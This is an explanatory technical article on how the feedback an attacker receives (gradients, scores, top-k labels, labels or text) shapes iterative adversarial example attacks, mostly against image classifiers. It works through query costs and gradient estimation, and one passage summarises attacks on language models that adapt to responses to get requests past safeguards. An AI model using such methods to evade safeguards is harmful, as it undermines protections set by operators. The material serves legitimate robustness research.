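# How the feedback an attacker receives affects iterative adversarial example attacks

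## Adversarial examples, iterative attacks and the attacker's oracle

An adversarial example is an input to a machine-learning model that an attacker has changed slightly, within a stated limit, so that the model gets it wrong. The standard case is a photograph that looks unchanged to a person but that an image classifier now puts in the wrong class. Attackers seldom find such a change on the first try, so they usually run an iterative attack, in which they repeatedly try an input and use the model's response to choose the next change.

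Responses differ a great deal between systems. A person who has a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) can calculate how a change to each pixel would affect the output. A customer of an online service may see only a few confidence scores or a single word. The service's operator could try to protect the model by returning less, but whether that works depends on what attackers can do with each kind of response.

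The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces early adversarial examples to a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li and to work from 2004 on linear spam filters, in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning. In 2013, groups led by Szegedy and by Biggio independently found that gradient optimisation reliably produces adversarial examples, and Szegedy's group coined the term. The definitions below use images because image classifiers remain the most widely studied target, according to *SoK* (Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023), a survey of 164 attacks.

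### From input to label

A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a class. In the notation of Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, the input $x$ is a list of numbers, such as pixel brightnesses on a scale from 0 to 1. The network first computes a list of raw scores $Z(x)$, one for each of $m$ classes. These are the logits. The softmax function then converts them into probabilities:

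$$F(x)_i = \frac{e^{Z(x)_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{m} e^{Z(x)_j}}$$

Every $F(x)_i$ lies between 0 and 1, and they sum to 1. The label is the class with the highest probability, $C(x) = \arg\max_i F(x)_i$.

Suppose a road-sign classifier gives a photograph the logits 4 for "stop", 2 for "yield" and 1 for "speed limit". Softmax turns these into probabilities of 0.844, 0.114 and 0.042, and the label is "stop". The probabilities preserve everything about the logits except a constant added to all of them. For example, the logarithm of 0.844/0.114 is 2, which is the difference between the first two logits. The label discards nearly all of this information and shows only which logit is largest.

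An attacker wants to know how close the model is to an error, and the margin measures this. It is the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes:

$$\text{margin}(x) = Z(x)_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z(x)_i$$

where $y$ is the correct class. In the example it is 2, and the model errs when it falls below zero. A change that lowers the margin from 2 to 1.9 leaves the label as it was, yet it is progress, and an attacker who can see the margin will keep it.

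*From Sound Representation to Model Robustness* (2020) describes the untargeted form of Carlini and Wagner's attack as minimising the margin, with a floor at $-\kappa$ that sets how far below zero the attack should push it. With $\kappa = 0$, the attack may stop at an input that is only just misclassified, and as *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) points out, any further slight change can then restore the right answer.

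Papers differ in the exact quantity they use. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues, 2026) uses the largest probability minus the second largest. Read literally, this difference is never negative, because the two classes swap places when the model makes an error, so an attacker who uses it must also check the label.

### Limits and goals

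Without a limit on the change the task would be trivial, since the attacker could replace a picture of a stop sign with a picture of a yield sign. The perturbation bound rules this out. It requires $\|x' - x\|_p \leq \epsilon$, where $x'$ is the changed input, $\epsilon$ is the size allowed and $p$ selects one of three common ways to measure size:

- $L_0$ counts the pixels that differ, however much each one differs.
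- $L_2$ is ordinary Euclidean distance, which can stay small when many pixels change a little.
- $L_\infty$ is the largest change to any single value, with no limit on how many values change.

Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, ran their main experiments with an $L_\infty$ bound of 0.05. On a scale from 0 to 1, this lets every pixel value change by up to a twentieth of its range, or about 13 of the 256 levels in an ordinary image file. The bound is meant to keep the true class unchanged, so that a new label from the model is a mistake, but it does this only roughly. Carlini and Wagner concede that none of the three distances perfectly measures what people perceive, and they decline to say which is best.

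An untargeted attack succeeds if the model returns any class except the correct one. A targeted attack has to produce a particular class $t$ chosen beforehand, so the attacker tries to drive below zero the highest logit among the other classes minus the logit of $t$. Targeted attacks are much harder, and the difficulty depends on $t$. Carlini and Wagner therefore report results for a random target class and for the easiest and hardest target classes for each image.

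### The attack loop

Iterative attacks differ greatly in their mathematics, but nearly all of them repeat the same four steps.

1. Propose a change to the current input and, if necessary, trim it to fit the perturbation bound.
2. Query the model, that is, submit the changed input.
3. Read the response and work out from it whether the change helped.
4. Keep the change or revise it, then return to step 1.

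The loop ends when the model makes the desired error or when the attacker runs out of queries.

*Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) describes SimBA, a very simple attack guided by feedback from the model. The attacker picks a random direction from a fixed set, such as making one pixel brighter, takes a small step that way and queries the model for the probability of the correct class. If the probability has fallen, the attacker keeps the step. If not, the attacker tries the same step in the opposite direction, since one of the two is likely to help.

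The attack in *Square Attack* (2019) uses larger proposals. At each turn it alters a square patch of the image, with a side length that follows a schedule, projects the result back into the bound, and queries. It keeps the new image only if a loss has dropped. A loss is any number that the attacker wants to make small, and the margin is one. Javeri and colleagues write this accept-or-reject rule compactly. For a loss $f$, a proposed direction $u_t$ and a step size $\mu$, the attacker computes

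$$h_t = f(x_t + \mu u_t) - f(x_t)$$

and moves to $x_t + \mu u_t$ only if $h_t < 0$. Everything that the model contributes to the attack passes through $h_t$. An attacker who cannot compute it, or who computes it wrongly, will keep bad changes and throw away good ones.

One iteration can take many queries. Some attacks submit a batch of randomly altered copies of the input, estimate from the responses which direction lowers the loss, and then take one step. Ilyas and colleagues used batches of 50, so their median of 11,550 queries for an attack with full scores amounts to roughly 230 steps.

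### The oracle

The oracle is whatever answers the attacker's queries in step 2, described by what it returns for each input. The term comes from cryptography, where an oracle is a black box that answers one defined kind of question and reveals nothing else about its workings. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2017) assumed an attacker who could only observe the labels that a remote model assigned to chosen inputs, "in a manner analog to a cryptographic oracle", and so named the target model $O$. They defended the restriction to labels as realistic, while noting that labels encode less about the model than probabilities do.

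Five kinds of oracle cover most of the attacks in the literature:

- A gradient oracle returns the derivative of a loss with respect to the input, which anyone can compute on their own machine for a model whose weights they have downloaded.
- A score oracle returns a score or probability for every class, as Clarifai's detector of indecent images did when Ilyas and colleagues described it in 2018 (it had two classes, so one probability fixed the other).
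- A top-k oracle returns the k highest-ranked classes with their scores, as the image-labelling service Google Cloud Vision did in the same period.
- A label oracle returns only the predicted class, like a face-recognition check that reports a match or a mismatch.
- A text-only oracle returns generated text without any numerical scores, which is what a person sees in an ordinary chatbot window.

The list runs very roughly from the response that allows an attacker to compute most to the one that allows least.

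The sources use different terms for these attacks. NIST divides attacks into score-based and decision-based, where "decision-based" or "hard-label" means an attack on a label oracle. "Black-box" usually covers every oracle on the list except the gradient oracle. "Oracle" has also been used more narrowly. *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (Tabassi, Burns and colleagues, 2019), a draft that NIST withdrew in 2023, used "oracle attacks" to mean collecting input-output pairs to infer something about the model or its training data, and classified adversarial examples separately.

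### What the oracle leaves out

Three other things affect how well an attack goes, and writers often run them together with the oracle.

The query budget is the number of queries the attacker may make. Ilyas and colleagues list three restricted settings, "query-limited", "partial-information" and "label-only". The first describes a budget, and its attacker still sees the probability of every class, while the other two describe oracles. Price is one source of a query limit. Clarifai charged upwards of \$2.40 per 1,000 queries after the first 2,500, so an attack with a million queries would have cost about \$2,400. Suya and colleagues describe a setting with no query limit, in which the model runs on the attacker's own hardware inside a secure enclave, a sealed part of the processor that hides the weights. That attacker may get every score, but no gradient.

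How much the attacker can change the input is also separate from what the model returns. In most experiments the attacker can set every pixel to any value within the bound. Attacks in the physical world allow much less control. NIST cites researchers who fooled a road sign classifier by putting black and white stickers on the sign, and others who misled face recognition with printed glasses frames. An attacker who disguises malware may be free to rewrite much of the file, but the program still has to run.

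The number of queries an attack needs also depends on what the attacker knows or holds before the first query, such as training data like the target's, or a surrogate model, which the attacker uses in place of the target to prepare changes. Suya and colleagues measured how much this can help when the oracle stays the same. Square Attack, with access to all scores, succeeded on every image after an average of 2,317 queries. They then prepared adversarial examples on four surrogate models and ran Square Attack only on the images for which these failed against the target. The success rate was again 100%, and the average fell to 117 queries. Someone who saw only the two query counts could mistake this twentyfold saving for an effect of richer feedback.

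NIST defines a white-box attacker as one who knows the model's architecture, training data and training settings. A gradient oracle is a narrower concept, because an attacker could receive correct gradients without knowing anything about the training data.

### Measuring an attack

Papers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempted inputs for which the attack reaches its goal within the stated limits. Researchers usually attempt only images that the model classifies correctly, because otherwise the model's existing errors would count as successes for an untargeted attack. The ImageNet classifier that Ilyas and colleagues attacked was right on 78% of images, so counting every image would give such an attack a 22% success rate before it changed any pixels.

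An attack's success rate means little without the number of queries it took. Against that classifier, with targeted goals and a bound of 0.05, the attack with full scores succeeded on 99.2% of 1,000 images and the attack with labels alone on 90% of 100 images. The median number of queries was 11,550 with full scores and 2.7 million with labels alone, over 230 times as many. The attack with full scores ran under a cap of one million queries, and under the same cap the label attack would have succeeded on fewer than half of its images. These medians belong to particular attacks from 2018, and better attacks for the same oracle may need far fewer queries. Papers often report the median rather than the mean because a few images that need very many queries can raise the mean, but a median taken over the successes alone leaves out the images on which the attack failed.

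The size of the change matters as much. With a generous bound, almost every attack on an undefended model succeeds close to 100% of the time, as Suya and colleagues found for attacks prepared on surrogate models, so success rates cannot distinguish a good method from a mediocre one. When they halved the bound to 8/255, success rates in some cases fell below 60%. Ilyas and colleagues used a bound of 0.1 against Google Cloud Vision, twice the one in their main experiments, so the two results are not directly comparable. Some researchers instead let the attack run until it succeeds and report how small a change it needed. Carlini and Wagner did this, and because their attacks succeeded on every image, only the size of the change was informative.

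The number of queries to the target also doesn't measure effort when the attacker does most of the computation on their own machine. Suya and colleagues recommend comparing running time for such attacks. In their tests, one method's success rate rose from under 20% to nearly 80% because they ran it for longer than earlier papers had.

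## What makes one oracle stronger than another

An exact ranking of oracles depends on whether an attacker who receives one oracle's response could work out another's from it.

### Computing one response from another

Oracle A is at least as strong as oracle B if an attacker can compute B's response from A's response to the same query. In symbols, there has to be a function $g$ such that, for every input $x$,

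$$O_B(x) = g(O_A(x))$$

The same $g$ must work for every model the attacker might face, because a $g$ chosen for one model could contain the answers. *Tight Lower Bounds for Binary First-Order Oracles for Convex Optimization* (2025) builds weaker oracles by applying such a function to the full response.

An attacker with A can then run any attack written for B by sending the same queries and applying $g$ to each response. The result and the number of queries are the same. So the best possible attack with A succeeds at least as often as the best possible attack with B, for any goal, perturbation bound and query budget.

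Statisticians know this ordering from a theorem David Blackwell published in 1953. Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues (2017) state it in *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* for two "channels", each of which gives an agent a signal about something hidden. If the agent could produce the first signal by processing the second, perhaps with added randomness, then the second is at least as useful for every decision and every prior belief. Conversely, if no such processing exists, the first signal is more useful for some decision, though that decision need not resemble any attack someone would want to carry out.

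Suppose a classifier gives a photograph of a cat the logits 2.0 for "cat", 1.5 for "dog" and -1.0 for "car". The attacker brightens one pixel by 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the logits become 1.9, 1.6 and -1.0. The margin between "cat" and "dog" has fallen from 0.5 to 0.3, two fifths of the way to an error. The oracle determines whether the attacker can detect this change.

| What the oracle returns | Before | After | Does the progress show? |
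|---|---|---|---|
| Slope of the margin for every pixel value | a list, with about -4 for the pixel in question | a new list | yes, before the attacker tries the change |
| All scores, three decimals | 0.604, 0.366, 0.030 | 0.557, 0.413, 0.031 | yes |
| All scores, two decimals | 0.60, 0.37, 0.03 | 0.56, 0.41, 0.03 | yes |
| All scores, one decimal | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | 0.6, 0.4, 0.0 | no |
| Top class with its score | cat, 0.604 | cat, 0.557 | yes |
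| Classes in order, no scores | cat, dog, car | cat, dog, car | no |
| Label | cat | cat | no |
| Text | "This is a cat." | "This is a cat." | no |

Some oracles are easy to rank. An attacker who receives all the unrounded scores can find the top class and its score, and an attacker who receives only those two already has the label. Neither step can be reversed. For example, the label "cat" could come with a score of 0.604 or 0.557.

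Rounding complicates this order. Scores of 0.446 and 0.454 both round to 0.45 at two decimals but to 0.4 and 0.5 at one decimal, so an attacker can't always compute the one-decimal response from the two-decimal one. Rounding can also hide the label, as when two classes score 0.504 and 0.496 and both become 0.50. A service that rounds its scores is therefore certain to be at least as strong as a label oracle only if it also returns the label.

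The gradient oracle isn't strictly the strongest either, because a gradient doesn't include the function's value. A model with a margin of 5 can have exactly the same gradients as one with a margin of 0.5. Optimisation theory avoids this problem by including the value in the oracle's definition. In *Lower Bounds on the Oracle Complexity of Nonsmooth Convex Optimization* (2014), a first-order oracle returns the function's value together with a subgradient, a generalised gradient. In practice, an attacker who has gradients usually has the model's weights as well, and can use them to compute every score.

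Oracles that return only text are harder to rank. "This is a cat, though it could be a dog" suggests a second possible class, which the label alone would omit, while a vague answer may leave the label unclear. A text-only oracle is weaker than a label oracle only if its text never reveals more than the label would.

### Imitating a stronger oracle with extra queries

An attacker with the weaker oracle can often compensate for its less informative responses by making more queries. Say that oracle B simulates oracle A with $c$ queries if the attacker can compute A's response to one query by making $c$ queries to B, at inputs the attacker chooses. An attack that needs $N$ queries to A then needs at most $cN$ queries to B. If the simulation is only approximate, the attack must also tolerate the error.

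In the cat example, the attacker can find the slope for one pixel with two queries to a score oracle. The attacker subtracts the old margin from the new one and divides by the step, which gives (0.3 - 0.5)/0.05 = -4. Computing a single gradient this way for every value in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels would take 150,529 queries, although attackers can estimate gradients from scores with fewer.

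Labels can reveal the same progress, but it takes several queries. If the margin keeps falling at the same rate as the pixel brightens, the label will flip from "cat" to "dog" when the pixel is 0.125 brighter than in the original. An attacker can find that point by trying a large change, then halving the interval after each response. Ten such queries locate it to within about 0.001. Starting from the changed image, the flip is 0.075 away, so the attacker can tell that the change brought the image closer to the flip.

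Label queries still don't recover the scores. Doubling all of this model's logits would leave every label unchanged but raise the probability of "cat" for the original photograph from 0.604 to 0.730, so no number of label queries can distinguish the two models. Labels are enough for the attacker if they can replace the part of the response that the attack uses.

For some problems, there is a proven lower bound on how many more queries a weaker oracle requires. *Information Complexity of Mixed-integer Convex Optimization* (2023) compares two oracles for minimising a convex (bowl-shaped) function of $d$ variables. One is a full first-order oracle, and the other gives a one-bit answer to any yes-or-no question about the same information. Ignoring logarithmic factors, a number of queries proportional to $d$ is enough with the full oracle, while any method needs at least on the order of $d^{8/7}$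 with one-bit answers. For $d$ = 150,528, the ratio between the two is about 5.5, ignoring constants as well. The paper also shows how to convert algorithms written for the full oracle to run on the one-bit oracle, so the weaker oracle can simulate the stronger one with more queries. These figures don't apply directly to adversarial examples, because the loss of a neural network is not convex, but they show that a weaker response can force even the best possible algorithm to use more queries.

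Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, ask a similar question about classifiers: how many label queries does an attacker need to find adversarial examples for half as large a share of inputs as an attacker with complete knowledge of the model could? The querying attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true labels, the data distribution and the learning algorithm, but not the training examples. After the last query, this attacker must commit to a rule for changing every input.

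The lower bound comes from counting. After $q$ yes-or-no answers, the attacker can have ended up in at most $2^q$ different situations, and so can choose among at most $2^q$ rules. Suppose that any single rule works against at most a fraction $p$ of the classifiers that training could have produced. If the attacker may fail with probability $\kappa$, then

$$q \geq \log_2 \frac{1-\kappa}{p}$$

With $p$ at one in a million and $\kappa$ at 0.01, this comes to 20 queries. The attacker needs many queries only if training could have produced many decision boundaries (the surfaces in input space where the label changes) that require different attacks.

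Głuch and Urbanke construct a two-dimensional task on which an attacker of a nearest-neighbour classifier, which copies the label of the closest training example, needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of training examples. For a simple kind of neural network on another synthetic task, their lower bound on the number of queries grows with the input dimension. They suspect that neural networks and linear classifiers may be far easier to attack than nearest-neighbour ones.

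### Two responses that the ordering cannot rank

One service built on a 1,000-class classifier might return the top label with its score, while another built on the same classifier returns the five highest-ranked labels in order without scores. Neither response determines the other. The top label and its score don't show which class ranked second, and the list of five labels is the same whether the top score is 0.604 or 0.557.

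The better choice depends on the attacker's goal. An untargeted attacker who wants to lower the score of "cat" can track that score with the first service, while the ranking from the second may stay fixed for hundreds of queries. A targeted attacker who wants the model to answer "teapot" may see "teapot" climb from fifth place to third with the second service, even though the score of "cat" has hardly moved. According to Rauh and colleagues, one can't in general choose between two channels by their capacities alone, but must also say what they are for.

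Counting bits does not reliably settle such cases. A response that can take $K$ different values carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, so a label carries at most 1.58 bits for three classes and 9.97 for 1,000. With 1,000 classes, a ranking of the top five labels carries at most 49.8 bits, while the top label with a two-decimal score carries at most 16.6. The ranking's limit is three times as high, yet in the cat example only the top score reveals the attacker's progress.

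The count is an upper limit, and actual responses can carry far less information. Near the photograph of the cat, nearly every query returns "cat". If 99 in 100 queries return "cat" and the other returns "dog", a response carries 0.08 bits on average, about a twentieth of the limit.

Even the bits that do arrive may be about the wrong thing. Rauh and colleagues give a small example in which something hidden has three possible states, with probabilities 3/8, 3/8 and 1/4. The agent gains nothing in the first state whatever it does, and gains 1 in each of the others if it picks the action that matches. Two signals are on offer, each with two equally likely values:

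- When the first signal is 0, states one and two are equally likely. When it is 1, the three states have probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The agent gains 1/2 on average.
- When the second signal is 0, state one has probability 3/4 and state two 1/4. When it is 1, states two and three are equally likely. The agent gains only 3/8.

But the second signal carries about 0.66 bits of information about the state, and the first carries only 0.31. Much of the second signal's information is about state one, where there is nothing to gain.

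Conversely, a response with very few bits can be enough to guide an attack. Attacks such as Square Attack and SimBA require only feedback on whether the last change helped. An oracle that returned a single bit, 1 if the margin had fallen and 0 if it had not, would let an attacker accept or reject every change correctly. The one-decimal scores in the table allow up to 10.4 bits per response, but an attacker who received them would not know whether to keep the brighter pixel.

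Mutual information, the average number of bits that one quantity reveals about another, is a better measure because it counts only information about a chosen quantity. Under the data processing inequality, processing a signal can never raise its mutual information with the original source. Garcia, Chen and colleagues (2023) apply this result in *Less is More* to label-only attacks, in which the attacker estimates a gradient from labels. The estimate can't reveal more about the region of natural-looking images than the true gradient does. They acknowledge that this is only an upper bound, and that without further assumptions there is no guarantee that the estimate retains any fixed share of the information.

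Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, use mutual information to predict how many queries an attack on a language model will take. They write $Z$ for what the attacker sees and $T$ for what the attacker is after, such as whether a request has got past the model's safeguards, and claim that reaching an error rate of $\varepsilon$ takes at least

$$N \geq \frac{\log_2(1/\varepsilon)}{I(Z;T)}$$

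queries. This can't be right in general. If $T$ is a coin flip and one response reveals it exactly, then $I(Z;T)$ is 1 bit and a single query is enough, but for an error rate of 1% the formula demands seven. Their version for a target with $K$ equally likely values rests on a standard result, Fano's inequality, and is sounder:

$$N \geq \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\log_2 K - 1}{I(Z;T)}$$

An attacker who learns one bit per query needs at least 17 queries to identify one hidden string among a million with an error rate of 10%.

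Kaneko and Baldwin ran attacks on seven language models and varied what the attacker saw. Attacks that adapted to the model's responses needed about a thousand queries when the attacker saw only the answer, about a hundred with logits as well, and a few dozen with the model's full reasoning. On a log-log plot of queries against estimated mutual information, the slopes for these attacks were between -0.97 and -1.03, so doubling the information roughly halved the queries. For attacks that rephrased a request until something worked, the slopes were between -0.32 and 0.26, and showing logits made no difference because these attacks never used them.

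### Oracle strength and attack strength

An oracle sets a limit on what any attacker could achieve with its responses, and a published attack may fall well short of that limit. Suya and colleagues found a striking case of this in their survey. They sorted the attacks, published from 2014 to 2023, by what each assumes about the attacker, along four dimensions:

- whether the attacker can query the target model before submitting the final input;
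- what the model returns, which may be a label, the top-k scores or all the scores;
- how closely the attacker's own data resembles the target's training data;
- whether the attacker has enough data to train useful models.

Only the second dimension describes the oracle. The first separates attackers who cannot query the model from those who can, and the last two concern what the attacker has before the attack starts. Combining the categories gives a table with 24 cells, 12 of them empty. Commercial services commonly return top-k scores, but only one of the 164 attacks, published by Ilyas and colleagues in 2018, was designed for them.

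To see whether this neglect mattered, Suya and colleagues built a second attack for the same oracle. They gave the attacker 100,000 queries, a targeted goal and only the top class with its score, the least a top-k oracle can return. A targeted attacker who starts from the original image then cannot make progress, because the response contains no score for the target class. Ilyas and colleagues had avoided this problem by starting from an image from the target class and moving it gradually towards the original while keeping the target class among those returned.

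Suya and colleagues did the same with Square Attack. The attack moves closer to the original once its loss falls below a threshold. The fixed threshold from the earlier attack worked badly here, so they replaced it with one that starts at 1 and halves whenever ten attempts in a row produce no useful change.

The new attack clearly outperformed the older one as the number of queries grew, and reached a success rate of over 30% within its budget. But for most query counts it did worse than SignFlip, an existing attack that uses only labels. SignFlip also keeps the target class on top while it moves towards the original image.

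An attacker who receives the top class with its score can ignore the score and run SignFlip with the same success rate. The best possible attack for this oracle is therefore at least as good as SignFlip, and the two attacks that use the score fall short of it. Researchers had put years of work into label-only attacks but had written only one attack for top-k scores. Suya and colleagues interpret the result the same way. They recommend also comparing new attacks with attacks that use less information. They suspect that adding the score to a label-only attack could produce a better one, though their first attempts suggest that this isn't easy.

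They also report that the best label-only attack succeeds 20% of the time with 10,000 queries, whereas attacks that use all the scores almost always succeed. The 20% isn't comparable to the new attack's 30%, because the new attack had up to ten times as many queries. The contrast with full scores suggests that scores help attackers a great deal once they know how to use them, but it too compares particular attacks. A measured success rate is only a lower bound on what an oracle permits, and establishing an upper bound requires a proof, like the one Głuch and Urbanke give for nearest-neighbour classifiers.

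Attacks with full scores had room to improve as well, despite far more research. Reza, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *GSBA^K*, borrowed a technique from a label-only attack called CGBA, which finds a point on the decision boundary and then searches along a semicircle for another boundary point closer to the original image. Their version uses the scores to find a better starting point and to choose the direction of each search. (The K in the name refers to how many of the model's top predictions the attack tries to replace, while the oracle returns every score.)

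With 10,000 queries, the new attack succeeded on 71.6% of 1,000 targeted tasks against an ImageNet classifier, with an $L_2$ limit of 4. Square Attack, until then the strongest attack of its kind, succeeded on 35.5%. With 40,000 queries, the rates were 98.6% for the new attack and 79.6% for Square Attack. On untargeted tasks with a limit of 2 and only 1,000 queries, the two were nearly equal, at 50.4% and 50.7%. Both attacks used the same score feedback, so Square Attack's result on the targeted tasks at 10,000 queries showed only about half the success rate that an attacker could achieve with that oracle.

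## From gradients to full scores

The usual attack with a gradient oracle is projected gradient descent, or PGD. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) still calls it the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences. An attacker with a score oracle doesn't receive gradients, and has to estimate them or attack without them.

### Projected gradient descent

Let $f$ be the attacker's loss, such as the margin. One step of PGD under an $L_\infty$ bound is

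$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t - \alpha \,\text{sign}(\nabla f(x^t))\right)$$

The gradient $\nabla f$ contains one slope for each pixel value. The sign function keeps only whether each slope is positive or negative, so every value moves by the same amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction lowers the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then returns the input to the nearest point within the bound. For an $L_\infty$ bound, it clips any value that has moved more than $\epsilon$ from its original back to the edge of the allowed range. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) writes the same step with a plus sign because its attack raises the loss that training tried to lower.

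Suppose a model has two input features and a margin of $3x_1 - 2x_2 - 0.6$. At the original input (0.6, 0.4), the margin is 0.4. The margin is linear, so its gradient is (3, -2) everywhere. With a limit of $\epsilon = 0.1$ on the change to each feature and a step size of $\alpha = 0.06$, the attacker first lowers $x_1$ and raises $x_2$ by 0.06 each. This gives (0.54, 0.46), where the margin is 0.1. A second step gives (0.48, 0.52), but both features are then 0.12 from their original values, which exceeds the limit. Clipping moves them back to (0.5, 0.5), where the margin is -0.1 and the model misclassifies the input.

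Moving every value by $\epsilon$ against its slope lowers a linear model's margin as much as any change within an $L_\infty$ bound of $\epsilon$ can. In a photograph, even very small slopes can add up. If each of the 268,203 values in a 299 by 299 colour image had a slope of only 0.001, moving each value by 0.05 against its slope would lower the margin by about 13.

Neural networks aren't linear, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after each small step. The search can still end at a point where no small change helps although a larger one would. To reduce this risk, attackers commonly restart from several random points within the bound. Mądry and colleagues tested how much the starting point matters by running PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The images came from MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes). The runs ended at clearly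 different points, but the final losses for each image were very similar, with no outliers.

From this, Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no attack that uses only gradients will find significantly better points than PGD. They didn't prove it, and they acknowledge that isolated better points may exist that gradient methods would rarely find.

### Estimating the gradient from scores

In the cat example, the attacker found a slope by changing one pixel value and comparing the margins before and after. Changing the value in both directions gives a more accurate answer. Let $e_i$ be the direction that changes only value $i$, and let $h$ be a small step. A Taylor expansion gives

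$$f(x \pm h e_i) = f(x) \pm h\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} + \frac{h^2}{2}\frac{\partial^2 f}{\partial x_i^2} \pm \dots$$

Subtracting the version with the minus sign from the one with the plus sign removes $f(x)$ and the curvature term, which leaves

$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{f(x + h e_i) - f(x - h e_i)}{2h}$$

with an error that shrinks with the square of $h$. This is the method of finite differences, and it takes two queries per pixel value. A 299 by 299 image in three colours has 268,203 values, so a single gradient costs 536,406 queries. At the price Clarifai charged in 2018, that comes to about \$1,300 for one step of PGD. Measuring from the original point in one direction only would roughly halve the number of queries, but the curvature term would remain as an error.

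*ZOO* (Chen, 2017) made finite differences usable for attacks on image classifiers. The name stands for zeroth-order optimisation, meaning optimisation from function values alone. The attack estimates slopes for some pixel values and changes those values without first estimating the whole gradient. It also searches over a smaller version of the image and concentrates on the pixels most likely to matter. Even so, Ilyas and colleagues estimated that a targeted attack with such methods on a classifier for the ImageNet photograph collection would take on the order of millions of queries.

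Their own attack changes every pixel value at once. The attacker draws a random direction $u$, with each entry from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and makes two queries to measure the slope in that direction:

$$\frac{f(x + \sigma u) - f(x - \sigma u)}{2\sigma} \approx \nabla f \cdot u$$

Here $\sigma$ sets the size of the change. Multiplying the measured slope by $u$ gives an estimate of the whole gradient. It is right on average, because the entries of $u$ are independent and have variance 1, so that $\mathbb{E}[uu^\top]$ is the identity matrix and

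$$\mathbb{E}[(\nabla f \cdot u)\,u] = \mathbb{E}[uu^\top]\,\nabla f = \nabla f$$

The attacker averages over $n$ random directions:

$$\hat{g} = \frac{1}{2\sigma n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[f(x + \sigma u_i) - f(x - \sigma u_i)\right]u_i$$

Ilyas and colleagues derive this formula from Natural Evolutionary Strategies (NES), an older optimisation method that improves the average loss over random points around the current one. So when $\sigma$ is not tiny, $\hat{g}$ estimates the gradient of a slightly smoothed version of the loss. The attacker then uses $\hat{g}$ in the PGD formula in place of the true gradient.

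In the two-input model, the slope along the random direction (0.5, 1) is $3 \times 0.5 - 2 \times 1 = -0.5$. Multiplying the direction by this slope gives the estimate (-0.25, -0.5), while the true gradient is (3, -2). The estimate has the wrong sign for $x_1$, but a step directly against it still lowers the margin because it raises $x_2$ twice as much as $x_1$. In general, the dot product of the true gradient and the estimate is $(\nabla f \cdot u)^2$, which can't be negative, so to a first approximation, a small enough step against the estimate never raises the loss.

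With few queries the estimate is extremely noisy. For $n$ random directions in $d$ dimensions, its squared length is on average $1 + (d+1)/n$ times that of the true gradient, so the cosine of the angle between them is roughly

$$\cos\varphi \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + (d+1)/n}}$$

Ilyas and colleagues used 50 queries for each estimate, two for each of 25 directions. For a 299 by 299 image, the cosine between the estimate and the true gradient is then about 0.01, which puts them only about half a degree short of perpendicular.

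That sounds hopeless, but almost all of the movement goes sideways, where the loss hardly changes. A step along the estimate achieves about 1% of what an equally long step along the true gradient would, and costs 50 queries instead of 536,406. Per query, the noisy estimate therefore achieves about 100 times as much. The sideways parts of successive estimates are random and partly cancel, while the useful parts accumulate. Ilyas and colleagues also add momentum, which carries some of each earlier step into the next. More queries per estimate do help, but quadrupling them only doubles the cosine. (All this treats the loss as nearly linear close to the current image, and takes the step along the estimate itself. The sign step in PGD behaves similarly if the slopes are of broadly similar size.)

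The attack's median of 11,550 queries is about a forty-sixth of what finite differences would need for one gradient.

### Dependence on dimension

How much must an attacker pay for the missing gradient as images get larger? Optimisation theory has answers for convex functions. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2013), in *Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization*, analyse methods that evaluate the function at two points per step and estimate the gradient from the difference, much as NES does. After $k$ steps, the expected distance from the minimum value is at most proportional to

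$$RG\sqrt{\frac{d}{k}}$$

where $R$ is the size of the region searched and $G$ limits how steep the function is. With full gradients the same bound holds without the $d$. The error is thus larger by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, and the method needs about $d$ times as many steps to reach the same error.

The proof assumes that the function is convex, the search region is bounded and the average squared gradient is finite. If the function values are noisy, both evaluations in a step must share the same noise. Duchi and colleagues first assume that the gradient changes smoothly, then drop that assumption and get a similar result with a slightly more complicated estimate. They also prove that no method using such pairs of values can improve on the rate by more than a constant or, in some cases, a logarithmic factor.

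Ilyas and colleagues refer readers to Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017) for a rigorous analysis of estimates from random Gaussian directions. Nesterov and Spokoiny show that, for smooth convex functions, methods using these estimates need at most roughly $d$ times as many steps as ordinary gradient descent. Duchi and colleagues report that their error bounds improve on Nesterov's earlier bounds by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ under appropriate conditions, which corresponds to $d$ times fewer steps.

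Exact values and unlimited computing power don't remove the penalty either. Kerger (2026), in *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization*, considers deterministic methods that receive the exact value of a convex function of $d$ variables whose slope is at most 1. To come within a certain small multiple of $1/\sqrt{d}$ of the minimum, they need on the order of $d^2$ queries in the worst case, ignoring logarithmic factors. With values and gradients together, about $d$ are enough. So even though an exact real number can encode any amount of information, an algorithm that receives only values needs about $d$ times as many queries. Kerger credits an AI model with solving the problem. He checked the proof himself and reports verifying the lower bound in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs.

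He also cites a recent result by Basu, Kerger and Molinaro that raises the lower bound for oracles returning single bits of gradient information to nearly $d^2$. This supersedes the 2023 bound of $d^{8/7}$ and the ratio of 5.5 calculated from it earlier for a photograph.

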